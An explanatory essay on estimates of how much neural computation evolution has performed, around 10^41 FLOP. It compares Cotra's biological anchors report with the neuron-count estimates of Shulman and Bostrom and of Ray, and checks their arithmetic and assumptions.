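# How much neural computation has evolution performed? Estimates near 10^41 FLOP and what they rest on

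## What is being counted, and why

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much computation all the nervous systems in the history of life have performed, measured in the arithmetic operations of an ordinary digital computer. The best-known estimate, about 10^41 operations, comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. This draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecasts when people might be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

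A neural tally is an estimate of the total neural computation evolution has performed. A careful one requires fossils, counts of worms in soil and wiring diagrams of tiny nervous systems. The people who made these estimates mostly wanted to know how much computing it might take to find human-level machine intelligence by search. They studied evolution because it is the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence.

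### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how a neuron typically does this. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals from other cells. If the voltage across the neuron's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical spike travels down a long projection called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. The expected size of that push is the synapse's weight, which changes with the history of activity in both cells.

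Some invertebrate neurons release neurotransmitters continuously, in amounts that depend on the cell's voltage, rather than in response to spikes. This matters because many methods of estimating computation start by counting spikes, and invertebrates make up most of the animals in a neural tally.

Nervous systems vary enormously in size. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, while the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,500 synapses.

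### Totals and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, which is a rate. Estimates of the neural computation evolution has performed are totals, so they are given in FLOP.

People easily confuse a total in FLOP with a rate in FLOP per second, partly because older texts write the rate as FLOPS and partly because the same numbers turn up for both. For example, on Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes (the phylum of small worms that includes *C. elegans*) together perform about 10^25 FLOP every second. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the same number as a total, in a rule from the EU's AI Act that presumes a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than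 10^25 FLOP.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give their result as a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, the speed at which a computer would have to run to replay a billion years of neural activity in one year. Two paragraphs later they loosely connect the same range with the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, which is a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are about seven and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the printed range. Without this conversion, the upper figure of 10^44 looks a thousand times larger than Cotra's total of 10^41. After conversion, the gap is more than ten orders of magnitude.

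### What it means for a brain to perform FLOP

FLOP cannot be measured directly in nervous tissue. Neurons move ions and chemicals, and Carlsmith states that his estimates do not assume the brain does anything resembling floating-point arithmetic. He estimates how many FLOP would be enough to match what the brain does. He compares this to asking whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can try to work out how many bricks would do the job that the steel does. If that goes well, you end up confident that, for example, 100,000 bricks is enough, though the steel bridge contains no bricks and a smaller number might also work.

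"This animal performs 10^4 FLOP/s" is shorthand for saying that a computer running at 10^4 FLOP/s, with the right program, could model the animal's nervous system closely enough for some purpose. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how close the model needs to be.

Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed to model a single neuron depend heavily on the level of detail. If a simple unit of the kind found in artificial neural networks is enough, the estimate is about 100 FLOP/s, from 100 steps per second at one operation each. The Izhikevich model, a compact description of a spiking neuron, needs about 10,000 FLOP/s, from 1,000 steps per second at ten operations each. A basic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which is electrophysiologically realistic, needs about a million FLOP/s, from 10,000 steps per second at a hundred operations each. The highest estimate is therefore 10,000 times the lowest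 for the same neuron, and any total built from these figures varies by the same factor.

Computation can also be estimated by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. For the human brain, Carlsmith assumes 10^13 to 10^15 of these per second and 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do. He also reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a human brain, which range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that treats whole populations of neurons together to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules.

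The obvious way to find out which level of detail suffices would be to simulate a very simple animal and compare the simulation with the real one. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had simulated a *C. elegans* that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, although biologists had mapped its connections by 1986. He also leaves out memory and the movement of information, either of which can limit a real computer before arithmetic does. A FLOP figure for a nervous system is best read as a rough estimate of how much arithmetic would be enough under a particular choice of model.

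### The formula and its shortcut

Sort the animals that count into groups: nematodes, insects, fish and so on. Write N_i(t) for the standing population of group i at time t, meaning the number of individuals alive at that moment, and f_i(t) for the FLOP/s of one such individual. The tally C from the first neurons, at time t_0, to the present, at time t_1, is then

C = ∫ Σ_i N_i(t) × f_i(t) dt, with the integral running from t_0 to t_1.

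The sum is the FLOP/s of all the counted animals at one moment. Integrating this rate over the period gives the total FLOP.

Nobody has the data to fill in that expression, so estimators collapse it. Let T be the length of the period in seconds, N the average standing population over the period, and f the average FLOP/s of one animal. Then

C = T × N × f.

The shortcut is exact if f is the total FLOP divided by the total number of animal-seconds, so that numerous animals weigh more than rare ones. For example, in a world with 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each and 10^10 large-brained animals at 10^15 FLOP/s each, both groups contribute 10^25 FLOP/s, and the average animal performs about 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s. Averaging the two species' rates without weighting them would give 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and multiplying that by 10^21 animals would overstate the world's computation by a factor of 25 billion.

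With Cotra's round numbers, in which a nematode stands in for the average animal, the shortcut runs:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and 16 + 21 + 4 is 41. A hundredfold error in any one factor therefore changes the answer by a factor of a hundred. The rounding is coarse (600 million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds), but a factor of two matters little in a calculation like this one.

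The sum over groups also depends on which animals it includes. A whole-biosphere count includes every animal with neurons, whether or not it left human descendants. An ancestral-population count includes only the populations from which humans descend. A single-line count follows one animal at a time, in an unbroken chain of parents and offspring from the first creature with neurons to a living human, so N is 1 throughout and the 10^21 drops out of the product. Cotra's wording fits more than one of these counts, because she describes the computation in all animal brains but then calculates with an "average ancestor".

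### A ceiling on the cost of search

Forecasters want the tally as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop human-level AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. If nervous systems performed 10^41 FLOP in the process, engineers who can plan ahead might expect to find something comparable by searching on computers with no more computation than that. Shulman and Bostrom quote an earlier version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The tally adds an estimate of how much computation would be enough. Cotra's evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes about as much computation as evolution's nervous systems performed. She thought it very likely that this hypothesis, or one requiring less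 computation, would hold with the methods of 2020. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, disputes her number but agrees that using as much computation as evolution did would give a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans.

### What happened, and what a rerun would cost

That argument conflates two questions that Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) separate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The first is how much computation evolution actually took to develop human-level intelligence. The second is how much people would need to get there by simulating something like evolution with modern technology. The integral is an attempt to answer the first question, and it leaves out several costs and savings that would matter to an engineer.

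Sempere objects that an engineer simulating the neurons would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs the state of the board in addition to its own network. He does not claim to know how much computation an estimate misses by leaving out the surroundings. His low-end example is a world like that of the video game Minecraft, which he puts at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end he suggests a planet as large as Earth with a complex atmosphere, and for scale he points to a weather-forecasting supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

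Running the weather machine for 10^16 seconds would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41, but a weather model doesn't include soil for a worm to crawl through. By Cotra's figures, each worm's nervous system takes 10^4 FLOP/s. Simulating a separate Minecraft world for each worm would take fifty million times as much computation as its neurons, for a total near 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* still thought the problem manageable, because one could simulate chunks of territory instead of a world per worm, use a smaller planet and concentrate the computing where the creatures are. The commenter also recalled Cotra's error bars as six orders of magnitude either way, and so thought that adding three would barely change the conclusion.

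The main open question is how detailed the simulated world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt list one critic's figure of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might still produce intelligence, but stopped, partly because the result would have rested on speculation about what evolution could have managed with rather than on what it did. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They think a well-designed test could judge an organism's competence with far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a lifetime.

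They also think a rerun could skip much of the computation that natural selection wasted, for example on the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, or on mutations that were lethal every time they appeared. Cotra mentions using smaller populations and less noisy signals of fitness. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the reduction could be 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25. That range is larger than any disagreement about how many worms there are. Better biology can improve the estimate of how much computation evolution performed, but working out how much an engineer would need depends on a reduction that nobody knows how to estimate.

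Rerunning evolution until it produced intelligence could take more computation than evolution performed on Earth, because evolution may have succeeded here by luck. Any species that can study its own origins will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere, so our existence is weak evidence that one Earth's worth of evolution is normally enough. Shulman and Bostrom analyze this problem, called an observation selection effect, and find that its strength depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence. Ahuja and Schmidt list a critic's allowance of up to six orders of magnitude for this effect. If intelligence appears on only one suitable planet in a million, reliably reproducing it would take about 10^47 FLOP, even though nervous systems on Earth performed 10^41.

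## Estimates built from a count of neurons: Shulman and Bostrom, Superintelligence, and others

Shulman and Bostrom estimate evolution's neural computation by counting neurons. Their calculation follows the formula above, but splits the computation per animal into the number of neurons in an animal and the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron. If M is the number of neurons alive at one moment and k is the FLOP/s per neuron, the tally becomes

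C = T × M × k.

They count neurons rather than organisms because anyone evolving an artificial intelligence has to test the candidates, which probably means simulating something like their brains.

### From insects to 10^25 neurons

Their count begins with insects, which they describe as dominating animal mass on land. For the number of living insects they use 10^19, a figure that the entomologist Curtis Sabrosky published in 1952. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect a fruit fly's brain, which they acknowledge is on the high side:

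10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons.

They multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans that drift in the sea) and everything else, which brings M to 10^25. Humans made up less than a ten-millionth of this total before farming, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

They call this rounding up "conservative", which is true for an upper limit on what evolution did. But they also conclude that replaying evolution is far beyond any computer they can foresee, and a high neuron count makes that conclusion easier to reach. Rounding down would have been the cautious choice there.

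### From neurons to operations

The estimates of computation per neuron come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation. An extremely simple neuron model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the cell into many segments and tracks the voltage in each, takes three to four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that describe whole systems of neurons together can take two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple neuron model.

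Shulman and Bostrom then ask how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of this in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than real time, so the required speed is M × k × 10^9. For the simple neuron, that is 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

Multiplying this speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total, which doesn't depend on the choice of a one-year replay, because a computer that took ten years would need a tenth of the speed. The table below shows the results for each neuron model, with computing requirements rounded to the nearest power of ten. The last column applies the same requirement per neuron to a human brain of 10^11 neurons.

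| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, cheapest | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 | 10^11 |
| Abstract, most expensive | 10 | 10^35 | 3 × 10^42 | 10^12 |
| Simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 | 10^14 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 | 10^17 |
| Multicompartmental, cheapest | 10^9 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^50 | 10^20 |
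| Multicompartmental, most expensive | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 | 10^21 |

### The bottom of the range

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one does not. Their least demanding model requires 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published figure.

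To get 10^31 with 10^25 neurons, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation roughly every 17 minutes. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for abstract models a second time would produce this number, but the paper contains no reason for doing so. A slip seems more likely than an unstated assumption. The correction here does not come from the paper and is only arithmetic on its stated inputs.

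With the corrected lower bound, the totals run from about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is just below this range, though it is well inside the printed range when that is converted to a total.

In chapter 2 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeats the calculation with the same inputs and gets the same range. He updates the hardware comparison by replacing Japan's K computer with China's Tianhe-2, which was about three times as fast. The book is much more widely read than the paper, so people who quote 10^31 as the low end may well have taken it from there.

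The error also affects what they infer about hardware. The K computer, the fastest in the world when they wrote, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimate that commodity computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. They conclude that even a century of this growth would not close the gap. A century at that pace adds about fifteen orders of magnitude, which would take a machine like K to just under 10^31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion therefore barely holds at the low end of the printed range. It holds comfortably with the corrected range, because reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years and reaching the simple-neuron figure of 10^37 would take about 140.

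Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that the case for evolving an AI depends on finding a much more efficient search, perhaps by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They point out that natural selection often worked against intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and can take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. An engineer evolving an AI could remove these disadvantages.

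### Is the cost per neuron reasonable?

The last column of the table allows a check against the human brain, on which researchers have spent much more effort than on insects. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, reports the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible for emulating a human brain. These require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 10^7, 10^11 and 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

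Even the least demanding of these, which AI Impacts lists as a spiking neural network, needs ten thousand times as much computation per neuron as the simple model in the table. A likely reason is that a human neuron has thousands of synapses, which a network model has to track, whereas 1,000 FLOP/s covers only the neuron itself. Using the most demanding model would raise the top of the replay range from 10^44 to 10^48 FLOP/s. The range could therefore be wider, since its per-neuron figures come from the same study.

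Carlsmith's figures are lower. His central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching a human brain works out to 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his work, he puts the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

The two sets of estimates are for different tasks, which explains much of the disagreement. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy a particular brain in detail, while Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to match what a brain can do. The second seems more relevant to a replay of evolution, which wouldn't need to reproduce particular animals. But human figures may not apply to small animals. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses on average, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for a human neuron, so if most of the computation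 happens at synapses, a per-neuron figure taken from humans will be much too high for worms.

### A more careful count

Ray (2017), in *How many neurons are there?*, went through the living animals group by group. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commissioned the work. For each group she estimated the population, found a species whose neurons someone had counted, and multiplied. She arrived at between 10^23 and 10^24 living neurons. The main entries are these:

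| Group | Individuals | Neurons in each | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 4 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 302 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 5,800 for most, 100,000 or more for a few | 6 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |
| Fish | up to 3 × 10^16 | about 5 million | 4 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Krill | 10^15 | about a million | 10^21 |
| Humans | 7.3 × 10^9 | 86 billion | 6 × 10^20 |
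| Wild mammals | 10^11 to 10^12 | about 500 million | 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 |

Ray's count of arthropods starts from the same 10^19 "insects" that Shulman and Bostrom use. The match doesn't independently confirm the figure, because Ray draws on the US Department of Agriculture's 1952 yearbook, where Sabrosky's estimate appeared. But she also looked into what the older surveys had counted, which was mostly springtails and mites. These animals are smaller than a fruit fly and, by modern classification, are not insects. In studies of English fields, they made up at least two-thirds of the total.

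She therefore assumed that only 1 to 5% of the animals have as many neurons as a fruit fly and that the rest have as many as a springtail. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons. The figure of 5,800 comes from the writer Brian Tomasik, who scaled down a fruit fly's count in proportion to body size. If these assumptions are roughly right, arthropods have between a seventeenth and a fifth of the 10^24 neurons that Shulman and Bostrom attributed to them.

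The tenfold allowance for other animals also looks too large. Ray's highest estimates for copepods, birds, reptiles, amphibians and mammals add up to less than 5 × 10^21 neurons, but the allowance adds 9 × 10^24. Most of the neurons outside the arthropods belong to nematodes and fish, which Shulman and Bostrom do not name. Ray's total includes both groups and is still only a tenth to a thirtieth of theirs.

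She estimated the number of nematodes in two ways. A study of soil at 12 sites around the world found an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil in the top 10 centimetres. She doubled the count to allow for deeper worms and added a figure for the sea floor from a review of 128 studies, which gave a total of about 4 × 10^20. An older source mentions "several million" per square metre of both land and sea floor. Five million per square metre over the whole planet gives 2.5 × 10^21, the top of her range.

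Ray estimates in her summary that the world has 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, but in the main text she estimates 10^24 to 3 × 10^24. Both ranges are still in the web version, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, which she last updated in March 2018.

The difference seems to come from the nematodes. The main text has an upper figure of 2.73 × 10^24 nematode neurons. At 302 neurons per worm, that is 9.04 × 10^21 worms, almost exactly a hundred times the 9.03 × 10^19 she reports for the sea floor. This looks like a misplaced factor of a hundred. Her stated inputs produce the summary's figures without it, so the lower total is the better one to use.

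The number of fish neurons is uncertain because it depends on how the total mass of fish is divided among fish of different sizes. An acoustic survey put the mass of wild ocean fish at about 10^10 tonnes. If nearly all of it consists of bristlemouths, deep-water fish that weigh about a third of a gram, there are about 1.4 × 10^23 fish neurons. If the sizes resemble those of the fish people catch, there are about 4 × 10^22. Ray knew of neuron counts only for the zebrafish and possibly the goldfish.

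This table can also be used to check an assumption in Cotra's report, that animals with very few neurons perform about as much computation in total as those with the largest brains. Sempere had not checked it but thought it plausible. If every neuron performs the same amount of computation, the assumption holds quite well from worms to fish, whose totals are within a factor of twenty of each other. It fails for mammals, which have less than half a percent of all the neurons, even counting today's eight billion or so humans.

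But some neurons may require more computation than others. If we count synapses instead, living humans have 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 and nematodes have roughly 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, so the two ranges overlap. The present human population is too recent to affect a tally over hundreds of millions of years, but fish have existed long enough to affect it. If their neurons have many more synapses than a nematode's, fish could account for most of the computation.

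### Neuron-years

Eukaryote Writes Blog also has an estimate for all of history, in neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). With this unit, there is no need to know how long animals live, which helps because nematode lifespans range from three days to 15 years.

For a low estimate, Ray took her lowest figure for living neurons and assumed that the number had been constant since insects evolved:

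2.29 × 10^23 neurons × 470 million years ≈ 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years.

She chose this date because insects seemed to hold a large share of the neurons, and because they colonised land at about the same time as plants, so they probably did not replace earlier animals with similar numbers. However, nematodes account for about half of the neurons in this figure, and the arrival of insects has no obvious bearing on how many nematodes there were before them.

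Her high estimate is 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years. It starts 540 million years ago, around the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appeared in a short time. She assumed that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total carbon in multicellular life, which she read off a published chart. Most of that carbon is in plants, so the method works only if the ratio of neurons to plant matter stayed about the same for half a billion years, and there is little reason to expect that it did.

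Vertebrates contribute 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years, nearly all from fish. That count begins 360 million years ago, when predatory fish diversified, because Ray reasoned that many kinds of predator could not have survived without plenty of fish to eat.

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs amount to 10^34 neuron-years, 15 to 90 times as many as Ray's. Most of the difference comes from the number of living neurons, and about a factor of two from their longer period. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Ray's figures give 3 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 FLOP.

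### Working from brain mass

The Median Group, a small research organisation, based its estimate on brain mass instead of a count of neurons. Its model uses the mass of living animals, the share of that mass in their brains, and how biomass has changed over time. To convert brain mass into computation, it divides an estimate of a human brain's FLOP/s by an estimate of the brain's weight, which gives a rate per kilogram.

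One of the model's makers described it as a rough check that took a couple of hours, and expected more careful work to change the numbers. The conclusion was that foreseeable computing power will not be enough to simulate evolution.

This method's advantage is that animal mass is easier to estimate than animal numbers. Its weakness is that it assumes a kilogram of brain does the same amount of computation in every species. This requires, at a minimum, that brains have similar densities of neurons, which is doubtful even among reptiles. Ray found a figure of 25,000 neurons per milligram for the crocodile, but thought it too low for small lizards and used 300,000 for them.

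### How far the arithmetic reaches

Combining Ray's neuron-years with the full range of estimates for computation per neuron gives totals from about 3 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^50 FLOP. Her high and low figures for neuron-years differ by only a factor of six. The other ten orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs, which counting more animals cannot reduce.

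The claim that nobody can replay the whole history of evolution neuron by neuron holds at both ends of the range of estimates. Even at 3 × 10^39 FLOP, the K computer would need about 10^16 years, and a machine a hundred thousand times faster would need about a hundred billion years.

Using the tally as an upper limit on the computation needed to develop AI is harder. Someone who wants to be sure that the limit is high enough has to assume the most detailed neuron models, which makes it so large that it helps little in predicting when AI might be affordable. A limit near 10^41 or 10^42 is more informative, but it requires evidence that a few operations per second, or a few hundred, are enough for each neuron.

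## The 2020 biological anchors estimate, built from nematodes

Cotra reaches 10^41 FLOP by choosing a date for the first nervous systems, a number of nematodes and a computation rate for one nematode, without counting neurons. The calculation fills about a page of her report.

### From one worm to 10^41

Cotra reasons that virtually all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems in our ancestry probably appeared around the time animals split from other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). TimeTree, an online resource that estimates when groups of organisms diverged, puts this split about 600 million years ago. Cotra uses 10^16 seconds for the time since then.

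She estimates that there are 10^20 to 10^22 living nematodes, based on Brian Tomasik's page *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*. She uses the middle of that range, 10^21, which falls within the range from Ray's more careful count.

She assumes that each nematode performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Her only support is a footnote saying that *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she doesn't explain how she converts synapses to operations. This works out to a little more than one operation per synapse per second. For the human brain she uses 10^15 FLOP/s, which is one to ten operations per second for each of its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. She therefore treats worm and human synapses about equally, so her comparison of worm and human computation mostly reflects how many synapses each has.

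Multiplying the last two factors gives the rate for all nematodes:

10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s.

She then does the same for living humans:

7 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

On these figures, the people alive in 2020 performed more than two-thirds as much computation as all the world's nematodes. The human population was far smaller for most of our history, but Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed similar. Ten million people, roughly the most there were before farming, would perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. She concludes that the "average ancestor" was tiny and performed about as many FLOP/s as a nematode. At that rate, an average population of 10^21 would perform 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

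The comparison with humans is a weak test of whether large brains matter, because humans are so recent, and fish would be a harder test. Cotra also has no evidence about past worm populations and assumes they were always about the same size as today's.

### Loose ends in the calculation

Cotra rounds 600 million years down by nearly half, and in the same passage she also describes the period as "~1 billion years", which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. With her other inputs unchanged, 600 million years gives about 2 × 10^41 FLOP and 1 billion years gives about 3 × 10^41.

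A few pages later, she writes that our ancestors collectively performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second, a third of the rate she derived. This stray figure may explain the stray billion years. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 almost exactly:

3.2 × 10^16 seconds × 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s ≈ 10^41 FLOP.

Both numbers seem to be left over from an earlier draft in which she reached the same total with a longer period and a lower rate. That would explain why neither fits the final version, but her report doesn't confirm it.

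None of these inconsistencies changes the total by much more than a factor of three. The missing animals are a bigger problem. Cotra notes that her nematode figure leaves out other animals with similar or smaller numbers of neurons, but she never adds them or insects, which have many more neurons each. She does say she had not investigated her inputs very thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them.

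### Why Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3,200 times larger

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give about 3 × 10^44 FLOP with their simple neuron model. For comparison, Cotra's 10^21 nematodes, at 302 neurons each, have 3 × 10^23 neurons, and her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

| Factor | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living neurons | 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 33 | 1,000 | 30 |
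| Seconds | 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 3.2 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 3.2 × 10^44 | about 3,200 |

Most of the first ratio comes from Shulman and Bostrom's generous rounding up, since Cotra's implied number of neurons is at the low end of Ray's range, which includes both nematodes and insects. It does not come from a disagreement about how many nematodes or insects there are, because Shulman and Bostrom never mention nematodes and Cotra leaves out insects.

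The second ratio could partly reflect a real difference between animals. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses, so 33 FLOP/s is roughly one operation per second for each synapse. At the same rate, a neuron with 750 synapses would need Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1,000 FLOP/s. The two estimates of computation per neuron are therefore compatible if the neurons that Shulman and Bostrom count average several hundred synapses. If most of them have as few synapses as a worm's, 1,000 FLOP/s is too high for a model that needs only one operation per synapse.

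Different dates account for only about half of the third ratio, since a billion years is 1.7 times as long as 600 million. The rest comes from Cotra rounding her time period down.

### A budget for training AI

In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defines transformative AI more precisely as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, so it would double every two and a half years.

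Cotra's description of the evolution anchor fits a compute budget better than a plan to simulate the history of life, though Misha Yagudin, who discussed the estimate with Sempere, found it unclear whether she had such a simulation in mind. Cotra does not assume a size for the model that someone would train with 10^41 FLOP. They could train an enormous model on about as much data as current trends suggest, or a smaller one on much more data. They could also let the model grow during training, as animals' brains did over evolutionary time.

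The hypothesis assumes that human designers can save very little computation compared with natural selection. Cotra's baseline is a simulation that starts with something as primitive as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. She is skeptical of the hypothesis and gives it a weight of 10%.

The other five hypotheses all need less computation. Three are about neural networks roughly the size of a human brain and differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. The table shows the median requirement under each hypothesis, rounded to a power of ten, and the probability Cotra gives that hypothesis.

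| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation up to about age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A neural network with feedback after hours or days | 10^34 | 30% |
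| Long horizon | A neural network with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The neural tally | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution's computation | not estimated | 10% |

### Why she didn't lower it

Cotra centres the evolution anchor on the tally itself, 10^41 FLOP, although she believes that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways, which might suggest a lower requirement. She does adjust the lifetime anchor, upward by a factor of a thousand, because AI systems need much more training data than a person does.

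She left the estimate alone partly to keep the report simple, and because she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She also thought she might have underestimated evolution's computation, for example by ignoring the precursors of neurons and the work that DNA does in cells. She calls leaving the estimate alone an "easy fudge" to make up for this. The fudge works only if the savings she ignores are about as large as the computation she may have missed, and she doesn't estimate either.

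Another reason not to lower the evolution anchor by more than three orders of magnitude is that its median would then fall below that of the long-horizon hypothesis. Cotra finds this strange, because the evolution anchor is meant to describe a world in which our training methods are less efficient than stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by making many small corrections to their parameters. This is a reason to keep the hypotheses in a sensible order, but it isn't evidence about how much computation an engineer would need.

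Finally, she expects some machine learning researchers to say that training needs much more computation than evolution performed. She disagrees, but thinks this hypothesis should give their view substantial weight.

A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Cotra could have divided the anchor by her estimate of how much more efficient human-directed training is than evolution, which would have made it a best guess about how much computation training will take. Instead, she uses the same number as her estimate of the computation evolution performed and as the middle of her estimate of what an engineer would need under this hypothesis. Her reasons for not adjusting the number have little to do with animals or engineering.

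### A soft ceiling

The evolution anchor matters more to the forecast than its 10% weight suggests, because it also serves as a rough upper bound on the computation needed. The weights in the table add up to a 90% chance that evolution's computation, or less, would be enough to develop transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra thinks someone could defend a 25% chance that it isn't enough, instead of 10%, but doesn't see how they could defend 50%. When she converts computation into dates, she assumes that if more than that is needed, nobody will develop transformative AI this century.

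Her main argument for the ceiling is that machine learning has already produced some of the abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation. Her example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her figures, animals' nervous systems together performed that much computation in less than a second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

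This is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution on particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because natural selection never favored skill at StarCraft, and AlphaStar can't do most of what even a simple animal does to stay alive. Cotra also argues that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than trends would suggest it needs. She sees little reason to think that even experts could be confident such a training run would fail, since most of them never consider anything so large.

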